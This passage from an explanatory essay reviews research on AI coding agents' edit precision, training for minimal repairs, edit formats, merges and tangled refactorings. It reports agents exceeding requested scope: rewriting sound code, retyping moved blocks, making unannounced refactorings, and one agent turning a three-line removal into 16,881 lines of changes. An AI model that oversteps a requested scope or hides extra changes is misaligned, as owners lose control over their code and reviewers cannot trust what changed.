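The models in this experiment had one attempt and had to write out the whole function. A coding agent can usually run the tests and try again. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, studied both ways of working. They put up to four separate bugs into each program and measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of the bugs a model fixed. Precision is roughly the share of its changed lines that were part of a necessary fix, with a small allowance for harmless extras. A model that corrects both faulty lines in a program but also rewrites eight sound ones has perfect recall and low precision.

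When instructed to make minimal edits to the main set of programs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time, but its precision was only about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, with a precision of 72%. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers had removed the programs that nearly every model repaired perfectly. On a second set, with longer bugs and some files from real software projects, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the time with a precision of 61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% of the time with a precision of 78%.

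Letting models see the test results and try up to three times raised the number of programs they fixed, but it did not make their edits more precise and often made them less precise. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, was the most precise of the systems that could run tests, but its precision was only about 50%. The error message from a failed attempt could help a model find the faulty line, but Chai and colleagues found that models often responded by rewriting more of the program. An agent that keeps going until the tests pass has no reason to undo the unnecessary edits it made along the way.

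This benchmark also confirms that instructions matter. Without the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Much of a model's apparent restraint may therefore depend on the user remembering to ask for it.

Most of this evidence is about code. Judging by the essay study, instructions for editing prose probably have to be more specific than instructions for editing code to have the same effect, because a model can find something to improve in almost any sentence and no test fails when it changes one. The list in the security policy example is meant to be that specific, but none of these studies tested such a list on a long document.

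### Training a model to make small edits

Users forget to give instructions, so it would be better if models preserved text by default. Zhu and colleagues tested whether training could achieve this. They broke 4,141 programs in one to ten places each, then compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make repairs.

The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the gold repairs. In a variant, the model wrote eight repairs for each program, and the researchers trained it on the three smallest that worked. Preference training, using direct preference optimization, also began with eight repairs, but it taught the model to favor the smallest working repair over the largest. In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each program, and a formula gave each attempt a score, or reward. Training then made the higher-scoring kinds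 of attempt more likely.

The reward for a repair that passed the tests was

r = 0.1 − e

where *e* is the excess edit distance, calculated in the same way as *E* above. A repair that failed got −0.2. A few cases show how strict this is:

| Repair | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, no excess | 0.1 − 0 | 0.10 |
| Passes, small excess | 0.1 − 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes, *e* of exactly 0.3 | 0.1 − 0.3 | −0.20 |
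| Fails | fixed | −0.20 |
| Passes, large excess | 0.1 − 0.4 | −0.30 |

A working repair with an *e* above 0.3 therefore scores lower than one that doesn't work. GPT-5.4's working repairs in the earlier experiment had an average excess of 0.395 and would have averaged a score of about −0.3. This scoring would be absurd for judging a finished program, since most people would rather have a bulky repair than a broken one. It makes more sense in training, where every program has a known small repair and the aim is to push the model toward it.

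The researchers then tested the four trained models on the same types of bug and on 20 types that were not in the training. One of the new types was a swap between `break` and `continue`, the same pair of words as in the Sketch case. They also ran a general coding test to check whether the training had damaged other skills. The model scored 32.6% on that test before this training.

| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | *E* on unfamiliar bugs | General coding score |
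|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on gold repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the gold repairs looks best only on the kinds of bugs the model was trained on. The model failed on more than half of the unfamiliar bugs, apparently because it had learned to reverse the specific kinds of damage in its training data. Its tiny *E* on unfamiliar bugs covers only the minority it fixed. Preference training and reinforcement learning fixed almost the same share of unfamiliar bugs as each other, but repairs from reinforcement learning had about half the excess, and only reinforcement learning left the model's general coding ability intact.

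The trained models also made smaller edits when working on real Java bugs, although the training had not included Java. For a 14-billion-parameter version, *E* fell from 0.105 to 0.074, while the share of bugs fixed went from 14.9% to 14.5%. Because the model fixed so few bugs, this is weak evidence about repairing real software, but it suggests that the model learned a general preference for small edits.

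### Why ordinary training can make it worse

The way developers usually train coding models may be part of the problem. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded small Qwen models only for repairs that passed the tests. The models got better at fixing bugs, but their edits kept growing. Such a reward is the same for a one-word repair and a complete rewrite, so it doesn't discourage a model from rewriting code it has not understood.

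Their alternative, PRepair, adds a penalty for large edits. It works without a gold repair, which is an advantage because real code doesn't come with one. For each broken program the model makes a group of attempts. If too few of them pass, the only thing that counts is whether an attempt works. Once enough of them pass, a working repair gets

reward = 1 − β × P

where *P* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that changed more lines than the other working repairs in the group, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A failed repair gets 0. As long as β is no greater than 1, a working repair always beats a failed one, however large it is. This avoids the odd ranking that the stricter formula produces.

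Ke and colleagues counted how often a single attempt both passed the tests and changed no more lines than the reference repair. On Python bugs that people had introduced by hand, a 7-billion-parameter model did this 60.7% of the time before the training. Training for correctness alone lowered the rate to 47.4%, even though the model passed the tests more often. Training with the edit penalty raised it to 81.6%, and the pass rate was slightly higher again. The differences were larger for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, where the rate was 36.7% before training, 8.5% after training for correctness alone, and 68.1% with the edit penalty. However, the Verilog test programs came from the same collection as the training data, so the Python figures are a better guide to how the method would do elsewhere.

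The penalty made the smaller trained model, which has 3 billion parameters, less likely to fix a Python bug within ten attempts. It fixed 81.1% of the bugs with the penalty and 88.4% without it, perhaps because the penalty made its attempts more alike. An agent that can retry many times might therefore miss some repairs it would otherwise have found.

### What developers' published rules ask for

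OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added rules for agents, comparing an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) required a model to stay strictly within the agreed scope, even when going beyond it would seem to benefit the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should tell the user and ask for approval. Within the scope, it should minimize side effects and prefer easily reversible actions.

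OpenAI published another revision on October 29, 2026. The new version organizes its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and changes the rules on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, leaves more to the model's judgment. It describes staying within what people have requested and authorized as part of good professional work.

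These rules support the case for preserving text, but they don't specify how much of a function a model may rewrite when a user asks it to fix a bug. The side effects OpenAI listed in October 2025 included spending money, sending emails, deleting files and changing external documents. Sixty extra lines in a function the user asked the model to edit are not clearly any of these. In the one coding example in that part of the document, a user asks the model to fix a memory leak, and it does so and names the function it changed. The example implies that the edit should be narrow but doesn't state a rule.

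The October 2025 version also recommended recording the scope in a partly structured format, so that software could check and enforce it. The suggested fields covered permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost. None was specifically for passages to copy exactly, so a list of them would have had to go in the field for additional details, even though it would be one of the easiest parts of a scope for software to enforce.

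Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. GPT-5.4, which wrote the 60 extra lines, came out in March 2026, about six months after OpenAI added its rules on scope.

### When the smallest edit is the worse repair

Many programmers would object to treating the smallest edit as the ideal. Suppose a billing program rounds amounts wrongly in three places and a customer has reported only one. The smallest repair that passes a test for the reported error leaves the other two in place. A good engineer would look for the same mistake elsewhere, and might replace all three calculations with a single shared one. An agent trained to keep its edits small might fix only the reported error.

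The measurements partly support this objection. Zhu and colleagues had one person examine 100 working repairs with a high *E*, without knowing which model had written them. Seventy-nine contained clearly unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes that the metric had wrongly marked as excessive, and four were unclear. Chai and colleagues found that in 1.9% of the low-precision repairs they classified, the supposedly unnecessary edit fixed a real bug that the reference solution had missed.

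The experiments also can't measure how often restraint does harm. Their bugs were artificial and had known, local repairs, so a model never had to choose between a small patch and a larger repair that fixed a deeper fault. A model trained on thousands of such programs could learn to edit too little, and its scores would not show the problem.

This is a good argument against using edit size as a target for every task, but a weaker one for letting the agent decide alone. Most of the excessive repairs in the audit were plainly unnecessary, and the person responsible for the code can't tell a valuable extra fix from a harmful one if the agent makes both without mentioning them while repairing something else. In the billing example, the agent should fix the reported error and tell the owner about the other two, because the owner may know that one of the odd-looking calculations follows a customer's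 contract. Whether agents report such things accurately is a separate problem.

An agent can also ask too often. OpenAI warned in its October 2025 rules that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. An agent that stops to ask about each doubtful line would soon have this effect, so it should normally collect its suggestions and present them once, at the end. A limit on the size of the edit can also help, if the agent stops when it reaches the limit and explains why the repair needs more. If the owner then wants the other two calculations fixed, the agent can fix them in a separate change, so that a reviewer doesn't have to pick the original repair out of a larger restructuring.

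## Moving and merging text without retyping it

Telling an agent to copy a section exactly is of limited use if the agent can't copy text without retyping it. Agents usually change a file by sending text to an editing tool. How much of the original the model has to retype depends on the edit format, the form in which the tool accepts changes.

### What each edit format leaves open to error

With whole-file output, the model writes the complete new version of a file and can get any line wrong. The other common formats leave most of the file alone. In search and replace, the model quotes the passage it wants to change and then writes the new one. A patch is a diff that the model writes, with a few unchanged lines around each change so that a program can find where it goes. The model can also give line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", followed by the new text.

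In search and replace, a change to the laptop rule would look roughly like this:

```
SEARCH
Employees must report a lost laptop within 24 hours.
REPLACE
Employees must report a lost laptop within 12 hours.
```

*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a typical set of rules for this format. The search text must match the file exactly, including the spaces, and must occur only once. (An empty search text means "rewrite the entire file", so a model can go back to whole-file output without leaving the format.)

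These rules help the tool find the right sentence, but they don't cover the replacement. If the model had written "should" in the last line, the tool would have accepted it. When an agent moves a block, the tool checks only the deleted text against the file, so the agent could quote `break` correctly when deleting the block and then write `continue` when inserting it.

An edit can also land in the wrong place. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) worked out in advance what each of 640 edits to Python files should produce. Althoubi then changed the files' indentation or shifted their lines, as might happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it, and applied the edits in several formats.

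| How the tool finds the place | Correct edits | Wrong edits with no error message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate search text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Patch | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In nearly all the remaining cases the tool rejected the edit, which is inconvenient but harmless, since the agent can read the file again and retry. The experiment didn't involve a model, so the table shows what happens once a file has shifted, not how often files shift. A file could shift, for example, when an agent reads it once and then makes three edits, because the first edit may move the later lines.

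Exact matching rejects many edits that a looser tool would get right, so toolmakers have a reason to allow approximate matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries up to nine ways of matching the text, starting with an exact match. Althoubi's results suggest that approximate matching is risky for larger edits. It silently went wrong in 39% of edits that had several separate parts.

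Even exact matching can fail when text is repetitive. When *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested edit formats, 11 of 97 search-and-replace edits failed, all because the search text occurred in more than one place. Contracts with many similar clauses would have the same problem.

In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) gave models 83 tasks, each changing one value in a settings file for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. One such value was the number of copies of a program to run. Each model attempted each task five times. When asked for the whole file, the small model gemini-3.7-flash made the right change and no other in only 2.4% of runs. The much stronger claude-sonnet-5 did so in 97.6%, but on six tasks it was right in some runs and wrong in others, so a team that got a clean file once could still get a damaged one the next time.

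Patches by claude-sonnet-5 did worse. A strict program accepted only 2.7% of them, mostly because the model got the line numbers wrong. GNU patch, a standard tool that tolerates such mistakes, applied 96%. However, about one in seven of those changed the wrong place or damaged a neighboring value, with no error message. Ignoring the line numbers and requiring the quoted content to match in exactly one place gave 67.5% correct edits and no misplaced ones. The pattern agrees with Althoubi's, but about 80 of the 83 tasks used the same file, so the percentages may not carry over to other files.

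Whole-file output is still a reasonable choice in some cases. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that it tended to be more stable over several rounds than patches or search and replace, though the models tested are now old. For a short file and a strong model, rewriting everything and comparing the result with the original is probably fine. But rewriting a 60-page handbook gives the model thousands of chances to change a word nobody asked it to change.

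Some newer tools label each line with a short tag computed from its content. In *hashline*, the model might ask to replace line 2, tagged "f1". If the line has changed since the model read it, the tag usually no longer matches and the tool rejects the edit. Two hexadecimal digits allow only 256 different tags, so a changed line would keep its old tag about once in 256 times. *pi-better-edit* (rianico, 2026) uses four characters and gives every line a different tag, which also distinguishes identical lines. The model no longer has to retype the old text to show where an edit goes, but it still has to write the new text correctly.

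### Letting a program do the copying

A clipboard tool, like the one Sketch's engineers gave their agent after the outage, lets an agent move a block without regenerating it. The agent gives the start and end of the block, the tool stores exactly those characters, and a second command inserts them somewhere else. If the block needs a different variable name, the agent changes it in a separate edit, which is small enough to read.

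When an agent moves a block with a clipboard tool, the diff looks the same as if it had retyped the block, so a reviewer gains little unless the tool also logs, for example, that it pasted lines 112 to 151 unchanged. The agent may also retype text even when it has a clipboard, just as GPT 5.4 often chose not to use scripts in DELEGATE-52.

For renaming, code editors already offer something better than a clipboard. They use a language server, a program that tracks where each function is defined and used. Kiro's *Refactoring made right*, a post about Amazon's coding environment, describes a function with eight references and three imports across four files. An agent that searched for the old name and edited each file in turn missed some of them. With access to the editor's rename command, it changed them all in one step. A similar command moves a file and corrects every import that points to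 it. The post gives worked examples but no error rates. A language server can also miss names that a program assembles while it is running. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), the agent plans a set of related renames and refines the plan with the developer's feedback, and the editor's refactoring tools carry it out.

Davineni applied the same idea to settings files. The model supplies only the name of the item, the field and the new value, and a program finds the old value and replaces those characters. The program stops if it finds no match, or several that it can't choose between. It was correct in all 415 runs. The comparison with the models was a little unfair, because Davineni gave the program the right field and value, while the models had to work from a description in words. The result shows that the program can apply a correct decision reliably, but not that a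 model will always make one.

### Reviewing the script instead of its output

Some changes are too specific for an editor's built-in commands but still follow a rule. An agent can write a script for these, and the reviewer can read the script instead of hundreds of edited files. Linux kernel developers have long done this with Coccinelle, a tool for changing C code. Its scripts, called semantic patches, look like diffs with blanks in them. Suppose every call to a function named `charge` now has to specify a currency:

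```
@@
expression account, amount;
@@
- charge(account, amount)
+ charge(account, amount, EUR)
```

The second line lets `account` and `amount` stand for any expression, so the rule matches calls with different arguments or spacing. Coccinelle copies the arguments over unchanged.

To check the result, a reviewer runs the script on the old version of the code and compares the output with what the agent submitted. If the two are identical, the agent didn't alter any lines by retyping them. Any differences are edits the agent made by hand. An agent that needs to make such edits should put them in a separate commit, so that the scripted commit still matches the script's output.

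A script's mistakes are consistent rather than scattered and random. If some calls should have used dollars, this script gets all of them wrong, so the reviewer still needs to think about exceptions and check a sample of the output. Prose has more exceptions than code. For example, a script that changes "IT help desk" to "security desk" throughout a policy would also change it inside a quotation from a 2023 incident report. But a person can spot that risk by reading one line of the script, which is easier than finding the altered quotation in the finished policy.

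### Rejecting edits that fail a check

Many edits follow no rule that a script could express, and the model has to write new text. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, describes a system for revising AI-drafted scientific papers that limits how much text each edit can touch. The papers are in LaTeX, a format that a program has to compile into a PDF. An edit goes through four steps:

1. The model sees the paper with numbered lines and proposes a replacement for at most 40 consecutive lines.
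2. The system makes the edit in a copy, compiles it, and searches the compiler's log for serious errors. (The compiler often produces a PDF even after an error, so the existence of a PDF proves little.)
3. It checks that every citation is in the bibliography or was already in the paper, and that every experimental result appears in the log of the experiments.
4. If the copy passes, it becomes the current version. Otherwise the paper stays as it was.

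Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short papers, creating 192 repair jobs. With qwen3.7-plus as the writer, the system accepted 75% of the proposed edits. It rejected the other 48 because the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. After Yang added a sentence explaining how to delete a line, the system accepted every edit. A strict check counted only 84.9% of the faults as fixed, mostly because the model had disabled a faulty command but left it in the file. With a second model, Kimi K2.6, the system accepted 87.5% of the edits, and 91.1% of those fixed the fault.

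No accepted edit contained an unknown citation or an unsupported number, but one replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence. The system accepted it because the source was in the bibliography. A policy editor built the same way could check every deadline against an approved list and still accept "should" in place of "must" within the lines it replaced.

In Yang's most striking comparison, a script that rewrote the whole section changed an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 jobs, while PatchWrite always preserved it. Yang wrote the script to make exactly that change, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would make it. Yang is also affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its product. A bigger practical problem is that when the system rejects an edit, it rewrites the whole section so that the job still gets done. For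 a document that matters, it would be safer to leave the fault in place and tell the user.

### Edits that require changes elsewhere

Limiting an edit to 40 lines can also leave a document inconsistent. If an agent moves section 6 of a policy ahead of section 4, every "see section 6" elsewhere may now be wrong. Correcting these references is part of the move, but an agent that reads only the moved section won't find them.

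*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by first having a model map the document. The map links each section, paragraph, table or figure to the parts that refer to it, depend on it, contain it or cover a related subject. Before an edit, the system follows the links from the target passage and gives the model only the most relevant parts, usually about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks that references still point to something that exists and flags changes in terminology that may affect other passages.

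The team at Microsoft tested this with six models on 1,900 editing tasks. Programs computed a consistency score, mainly from cross-references, terminology and section structure. The average score was 56.6% when the model received the whole document and 76.5% with LEDGER. Giving the model more than 1,500 tokens of context made almost no difference. This fits the finding in DELEGATE-52 that irrelevant files do harm.

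LEDGER did worst on structural reorganization, with a consistency score of 54%, and Wang and colleagues warn that merging chapters may require a completely new map. The map can also be wrong, because a model generates it. A high consistency score doesn't mean that the untouched paragraphs survived word for word, which has to be checked separately. Still, a list of affected passages helps a reviewer see why a request about section 6 led to an edit in section 9.

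### How a three-way merge works

A merge combines two versions of a file that different people have changed separately. Git and similar tools do this by comparing both versions with the base, the last version they had in common. Suppose the security and HR teams each edited a copy of the same policy, in which these three rules are in separate paragraphs:

| Rule | Base | Security's version | HR's version | Merged version |
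|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a lost laptop within | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Send the report to the | IT help desk | IT help desk | security desk | security desk |
| Managers review reports every | month | week | quarter | Conflict |

If only one team changed a paragraph, the program takes that team's version. If both made the same change, it keeps that change. If they made different changes, it marks a conflict for a person to resolve. All the merged text outside the conflicts is copied exactly from one of the two files.

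Without the base version, nobody could tell from the two edited policies whether security had shortened the deadline to 12 hours or HR had lengthened it to 24. An agent asked to merge two handbooks often lacks the base, and may pick whichever rule sounds more sensible. If the handbooks have a common ancestor, finding it first lets the agent copy text in many cases where it would otherwise guess.

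A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. Suppose HR changes "IT help desk" to "security desk" everywhere, while security adds a paragraph beginning "The IT help desk will lock the laptop." The edits don't overlap, so the program accepts both, and the policy now assigns a task to a desk that no longer exists. *fun with recreating evil merge* (2015), a post on a blog about Git, describes the same problem in code, where one person renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name.

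Whoever does the merge should correct the new paragraph to "The security desk will lock the laptop", a sentence that neither team wrote. Git users call this an evil merge, which Narebski (2007) defined in Git's glossary as a merge that introduces changes found in none of its parents (the versions being merged). The correction here is good despite the name, but a harmful edit can get into a merge in the same way, and reviewers seldom look for it there.

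### Finding what someone added during a merge

A diff between the merged policy and security's version includes all of HR's changes, and a diff against HR's version includes all of security's. In a long document, a single altered word is easy to miss in either diff. Git's history command doesn't show a diff for merges unless the user asks for one.

In 2021 the Git developer Elijah Newren proposed an option called remerge-diff that solves most of this problem. Git repeats the merge automatically, leaving any conflicts marked, and then shows how the merge that someone actually saved differs from the automatic one. The changes that Git could combine by itself drop out. If an agent had merged the two policies, the output might look like this, in simplified form:

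```
-Employees must report a lost laptop within 12 hours.
+Employees should report a lost laptop within 12 hours.

-<<<<<<< security
-Managers review reports every week.
-=======
-Managers review reports every quarter.
->>>>>>> HR
+Managers review reports every week.
```

The second change is how the agent resolved the conflict, and someone needs to decide whether to keep security's version. The first is more suspicious because that paragraph had no conflict, so the agent had no need to edit it. Newren's commit message, *show, log*, mentions both kinds of edit and notes that people might use a merge "to hide other random changes".

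Remerge-diff works only if Git has recorded a merge. If an agent reads two files, writes a combined one and saves it as an ordinary commit, Git has no merge to repeat. Many teams also squash a branch into a single commit when they accept it, which discards the link to the second parent. As Newren proposed it, the option skipped merges of three or more branches. Teams that let agents merge branches should therefore have them start from Git's automatic merge and save the result as a merge commit.

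### How often models resolve conflicts correctly

Agents that work in parallel often produce merge conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges for 747 pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time. The pull requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Developers may want a model to resolve these conflicts too.

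In *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) collected 7,938 real merge conflicts in 11 programming languages and compared models' answers with the code the developers had settled on. They ignored differences in comments and spacing, and told the models to leave a conflict in place if unsure.

| Model | Same code as the developers | Different code | Left the conflict in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
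| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved the most conflicts correctly, but it also produced the most code that differed from the developers'. Schesch and Ernst argue that a bad resolution is worse for a programmer than an unresolved conflict. If it costs *c* times as much as a good one saves, then

net benefit = share with the same code − *c* × share with different code

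With *c* = 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 all score between 10 and 11 points, even though Grok 4 left nearly half the conflicts alone. With *c* = 2, all four models do more harm than good. This scoring is too harsh, because some of the code counted as different was surely a valid alternative. The models also saw at most 20 lines on either side of a conflict, and all date from 2025.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested newer models on a smaller set of conflicts, this time requiring an answer to each one. A model judged whether each answer was equivalent to the developer's. When the two sides were truly incompatible, GPT-5.4's answer was judged equivalent in 27 of 49 cases (55%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 29 of 47 (62%).

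These figures are minimums. In an earlier check against human ratings, the judge never accepted a bad merge but recognized only 64.6% of the good ones. If it missed good merges from GPT-5.4 at the same rate, the model's true rate would be about 0.55 ÷ 0.646, or 85%. That is a rough guess, since Shen checked the judge on the output of older merge tools, not on answers from models. The judge also accepted four of the five answers, out of the models' 132, that left code structurally invalid, for instance by declaring the same thing twice. A program that parses the code catches such errors without a model.

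The best of the older tools, AutoMerge, matched the developer in 37% of the 49 conflicts. Much of the gap came from conflicts that it declined to resolve. For someone who wants a draft to review, the models' willingness to answer every time is an advantage. For someone who won't check, it is a drawback, because an unresolved conflict is obvious and a wrong resolution is not. (Conventional tools make silent mistakes too. *MergirafSemi* (2026) counts cases in which a tool reports no conflict but the merged program fails to compile or fails its tests.)

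The models make some errors because they aren't given the relevant code. *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel in which two related changes are 99 lines apart, so a model given only the lines around one of them has no information about the other. Their system uses program analysis to find such connections and includes the related code in the request. It brought a small open model's answers about 10% to 13% closer to the developers' own on three measures of similarity.

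Reviewers can also check for new lines, since most resolutions contain none. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (Campos Junior and Murta, 2026) cites a finding by Ghiotto and colleagues that developers resolved 87% of conflicts using only lines already in one version or the other. A simple program can flag every line of a model's answer that came from neither version, and a person can start there. This check won't catch a merge that keeps the wrong team's deadline, since that line is in one of the versions.

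### Keeping a source for each paragraph

Prose merges often have no base and no useful lines to compare, because the two documents cover the same ground in different words. The principle of copying what can be copied still applies. Before an agent merges a security policy with a staff handbook, a program can number the paragraphs in both. The agent then submits a plan instead of a finished document:

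| Merged text | Source | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees must report a lost laptop within 12 hours. | Security policy, paragraph 14 | Exact copy |
| Send the report to the security desk and tell your manager. | Security policy, paragraph 15; staff handbook, paragraph 31 | Combined |
| This section also applies to company phones. | None | New |
| (Left out) | Staff handbook, paragraph 30 | Repeats security policy, paragraph 14 |

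For each exact copy, the agent gives only the paragraph number, and the program inserts the original text. The agent writes only the combined and new paragraphs. The program can check that every paragraph of both sources appears in the plan, so the agent can't drop one without listing it. The owners can keep the table of sources in a separate file with the published handbook to avoid cluttering the text.

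None of the experiments above tested such a plan on prose, and it would be excessive for merging two sets of meeting notes. It also depends partly on the agent's judgment, because a program can confirm that a paragraph is an exact copy, but not that a combined paragraph preserves both sources or that an omitted one was a duplicate. The compliance officer should read the omissions especially carefully. If paragraph 30 of the handbook also covered contractors, leaving it out changed who has to report a lost laptop, and a reader couldn't tell from the merged text alone.

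## Separating restructuring from changes in behavior

From the merge plan, a reviewer knows which paragraphs to read and which ones a program can check. Code reviewers need the same information, but they often get what programmers call a tangled change, a single commit or pull request that mixes edits with different purposes, such as a refactoring and a bug fix.

A reviewer only needs to check that a moved block's text is still the same, without having to understand it, but for a change in logic they have to work out what the program will now do and whether that is right. In a tangled diff, they have to decide line by line which kind of edit they are looking at, and the reviewer at Sketch got this wrong for one line.

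### A 2,000-line change in three commits

Suppose an agent has to change how a billing program calculates late fees. It moves 1,900 lines into a new file and rewrites another 100. It also gives one function a clearer name, which affects 40 of the moved lines. The agent could save all this as one commit, or as three:

```
1. Move the fee functions to fees.py. No other changes.
2. Rename calc() to late_fee().
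3. Charge late fees as a percentage, not a fixed amount.
```

The table uses an illustrative reading speed of 400 lines an hour and counts each moved line once, even though a diff shows it twice.

| What the reviewer gets | Lines to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One commit | 2,000 | 5 hours |
| Move commit, after a program has compared the old and new text | 0 | None |
| Rename commit | 40 | 6 minutes |
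| Behavior commit | 100 | 15 minutes |

Reviewing the three commits takes 21 minutes, plus the time needed to run the comparison. All of the time saved comes from leaving the 1,900 lines unread. Reading all three commits line by line would take slightly more than five hours, because the renamed lines appear twice.

A reviewer can safely skip those lines only if a program has compared them. The agent's message ("No other changes") isn't enough, because an agent that got a word wrong while retyping the block would probably write the same message. If the agent typed `continue` instead of `break`, that would be the only difference the program found in a clean move commit, but in the tangled version the program would list it among as many as 140 lines that were supposed to change.

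When code moves to a new file, that file may need import lines, which the comparison will list for the reviewer to read. Identical text can also behave differently in a new place, for example if a name refers to something else there, so the tests still have to run.

### How often agents mix the two

Agents often restructure code without mentioning it in the commit message. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents had made to open-source Java projects. A detection program found 51,412 refactorings in them, 36.6% of which were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring.

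The true share is probably higher, because the keyword search of commit messages included very general words such as "fix", "add" and "change". A commit with the message "Fix late fee" would have counted as announcing any refactoring it contained.

Horikawa and colleagues describe the unannounced refactorings as sporadic, but their figures suggest otherwise. Only 5,789 of the commits contained any refactoring, and 3,907 of those had a matching message. The 18,801 unannounced refactorings were therefore in the other 1,882 commits, about ten in each, compared with about eight in each commit that announced them. A few huge commits may have raised both averages. OpenAI Codex made nearly nine in ten of all the commits, so the study provides little evidence about other agents.

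*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some extreme cases. One agent had to remove three lines of dead code (code that never runs) and produced 16,881 lines of structural changes in 89 files. Another only had to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test, but it added so much defensive code that the developers told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

In the study's main data, which Tian and colleagues published in May 2026, agents tangled their changes less often than people did. The researchers examined 3,691 patches that agents had written for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. They found at least one tangled refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human developers' patches.

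This is only weakly reassuring. The 12 models date from early 2025 or before and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current agents may behave differently. The human patches were the accepted solutions, while many of the agents' patches failed, and a patch that does too little has less opportunity to restructure anything. The detector also recognized only refactoring, so it would have missed most of the new code in GPT-5.4's 60-line fix for a one-line bug.

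### Tangled patches that don't compile

In the same data, tangled patches were less likely to compile, or build into a program that can run. The odds ratio was 0.42 after adjusting for patch size, task difficulty, the model and other factors. If an untangled patch had a 60% chance of compiling, a comparable tangled patch would have about a 39% chance. Tangling was not significantly associated with whether the patch solved the issue.

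In one of the failures, for example, the agent had to make a method accept a third argument in some situations. The successful patches added a second version of the method and left the two-argument version unchanged. The failed patch added the third argument to the existing method, but the parent class required a two-argument version, so the program no longer compiled.

In other cases, the detector labeled damage as refactoring. One agent overwrote the top of a file with an unrelated test, which the detector classified as moving a class. The patch failed because the file was broken, not because it mixed two purposes, so the odds ratio partly measures botched edits.

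Tian and colleagues then tried to clean up the patches by having a model remove or repair any refactoring it judged unnecessary or unsafe. Averaged over two models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%. It reached about 30% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting share was low because the test covered only patches that the model had flagged and that had not solved the issue. The cleanup turned only 6 of DeepSeek's 476 patches and 16 of Gemini's 370 into working solutions. The researchers compared the results with the original patches, but not with a second attempt at repair that ignored refactoring, so some of the gain may simply come from giving a broken patch to another model.

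The paper also states that 50% to 71% of agent-generated patches contain an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. This is misleading because the percentages are based only on patches that already contained a tangled refactoring. Gemini flagged 399 of 791 such patches and DeepSeek flagged 561 of 787, or about 11% and 15% of all 3,691 patches. The two models disagreed widely, and the researchers did not have people check the models' judgments on any large scale.

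### Do reviewers find more defects in a split change?

In the most relevant experiment, reviewers did not find more defects when a refactoring was separated from a new feature. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review a change of around 100 lines to a small Java game. The change combined a refactoring with a new feature and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants got everything in one pull request, and the other half got the refactoring and the feature in separate ones.

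| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

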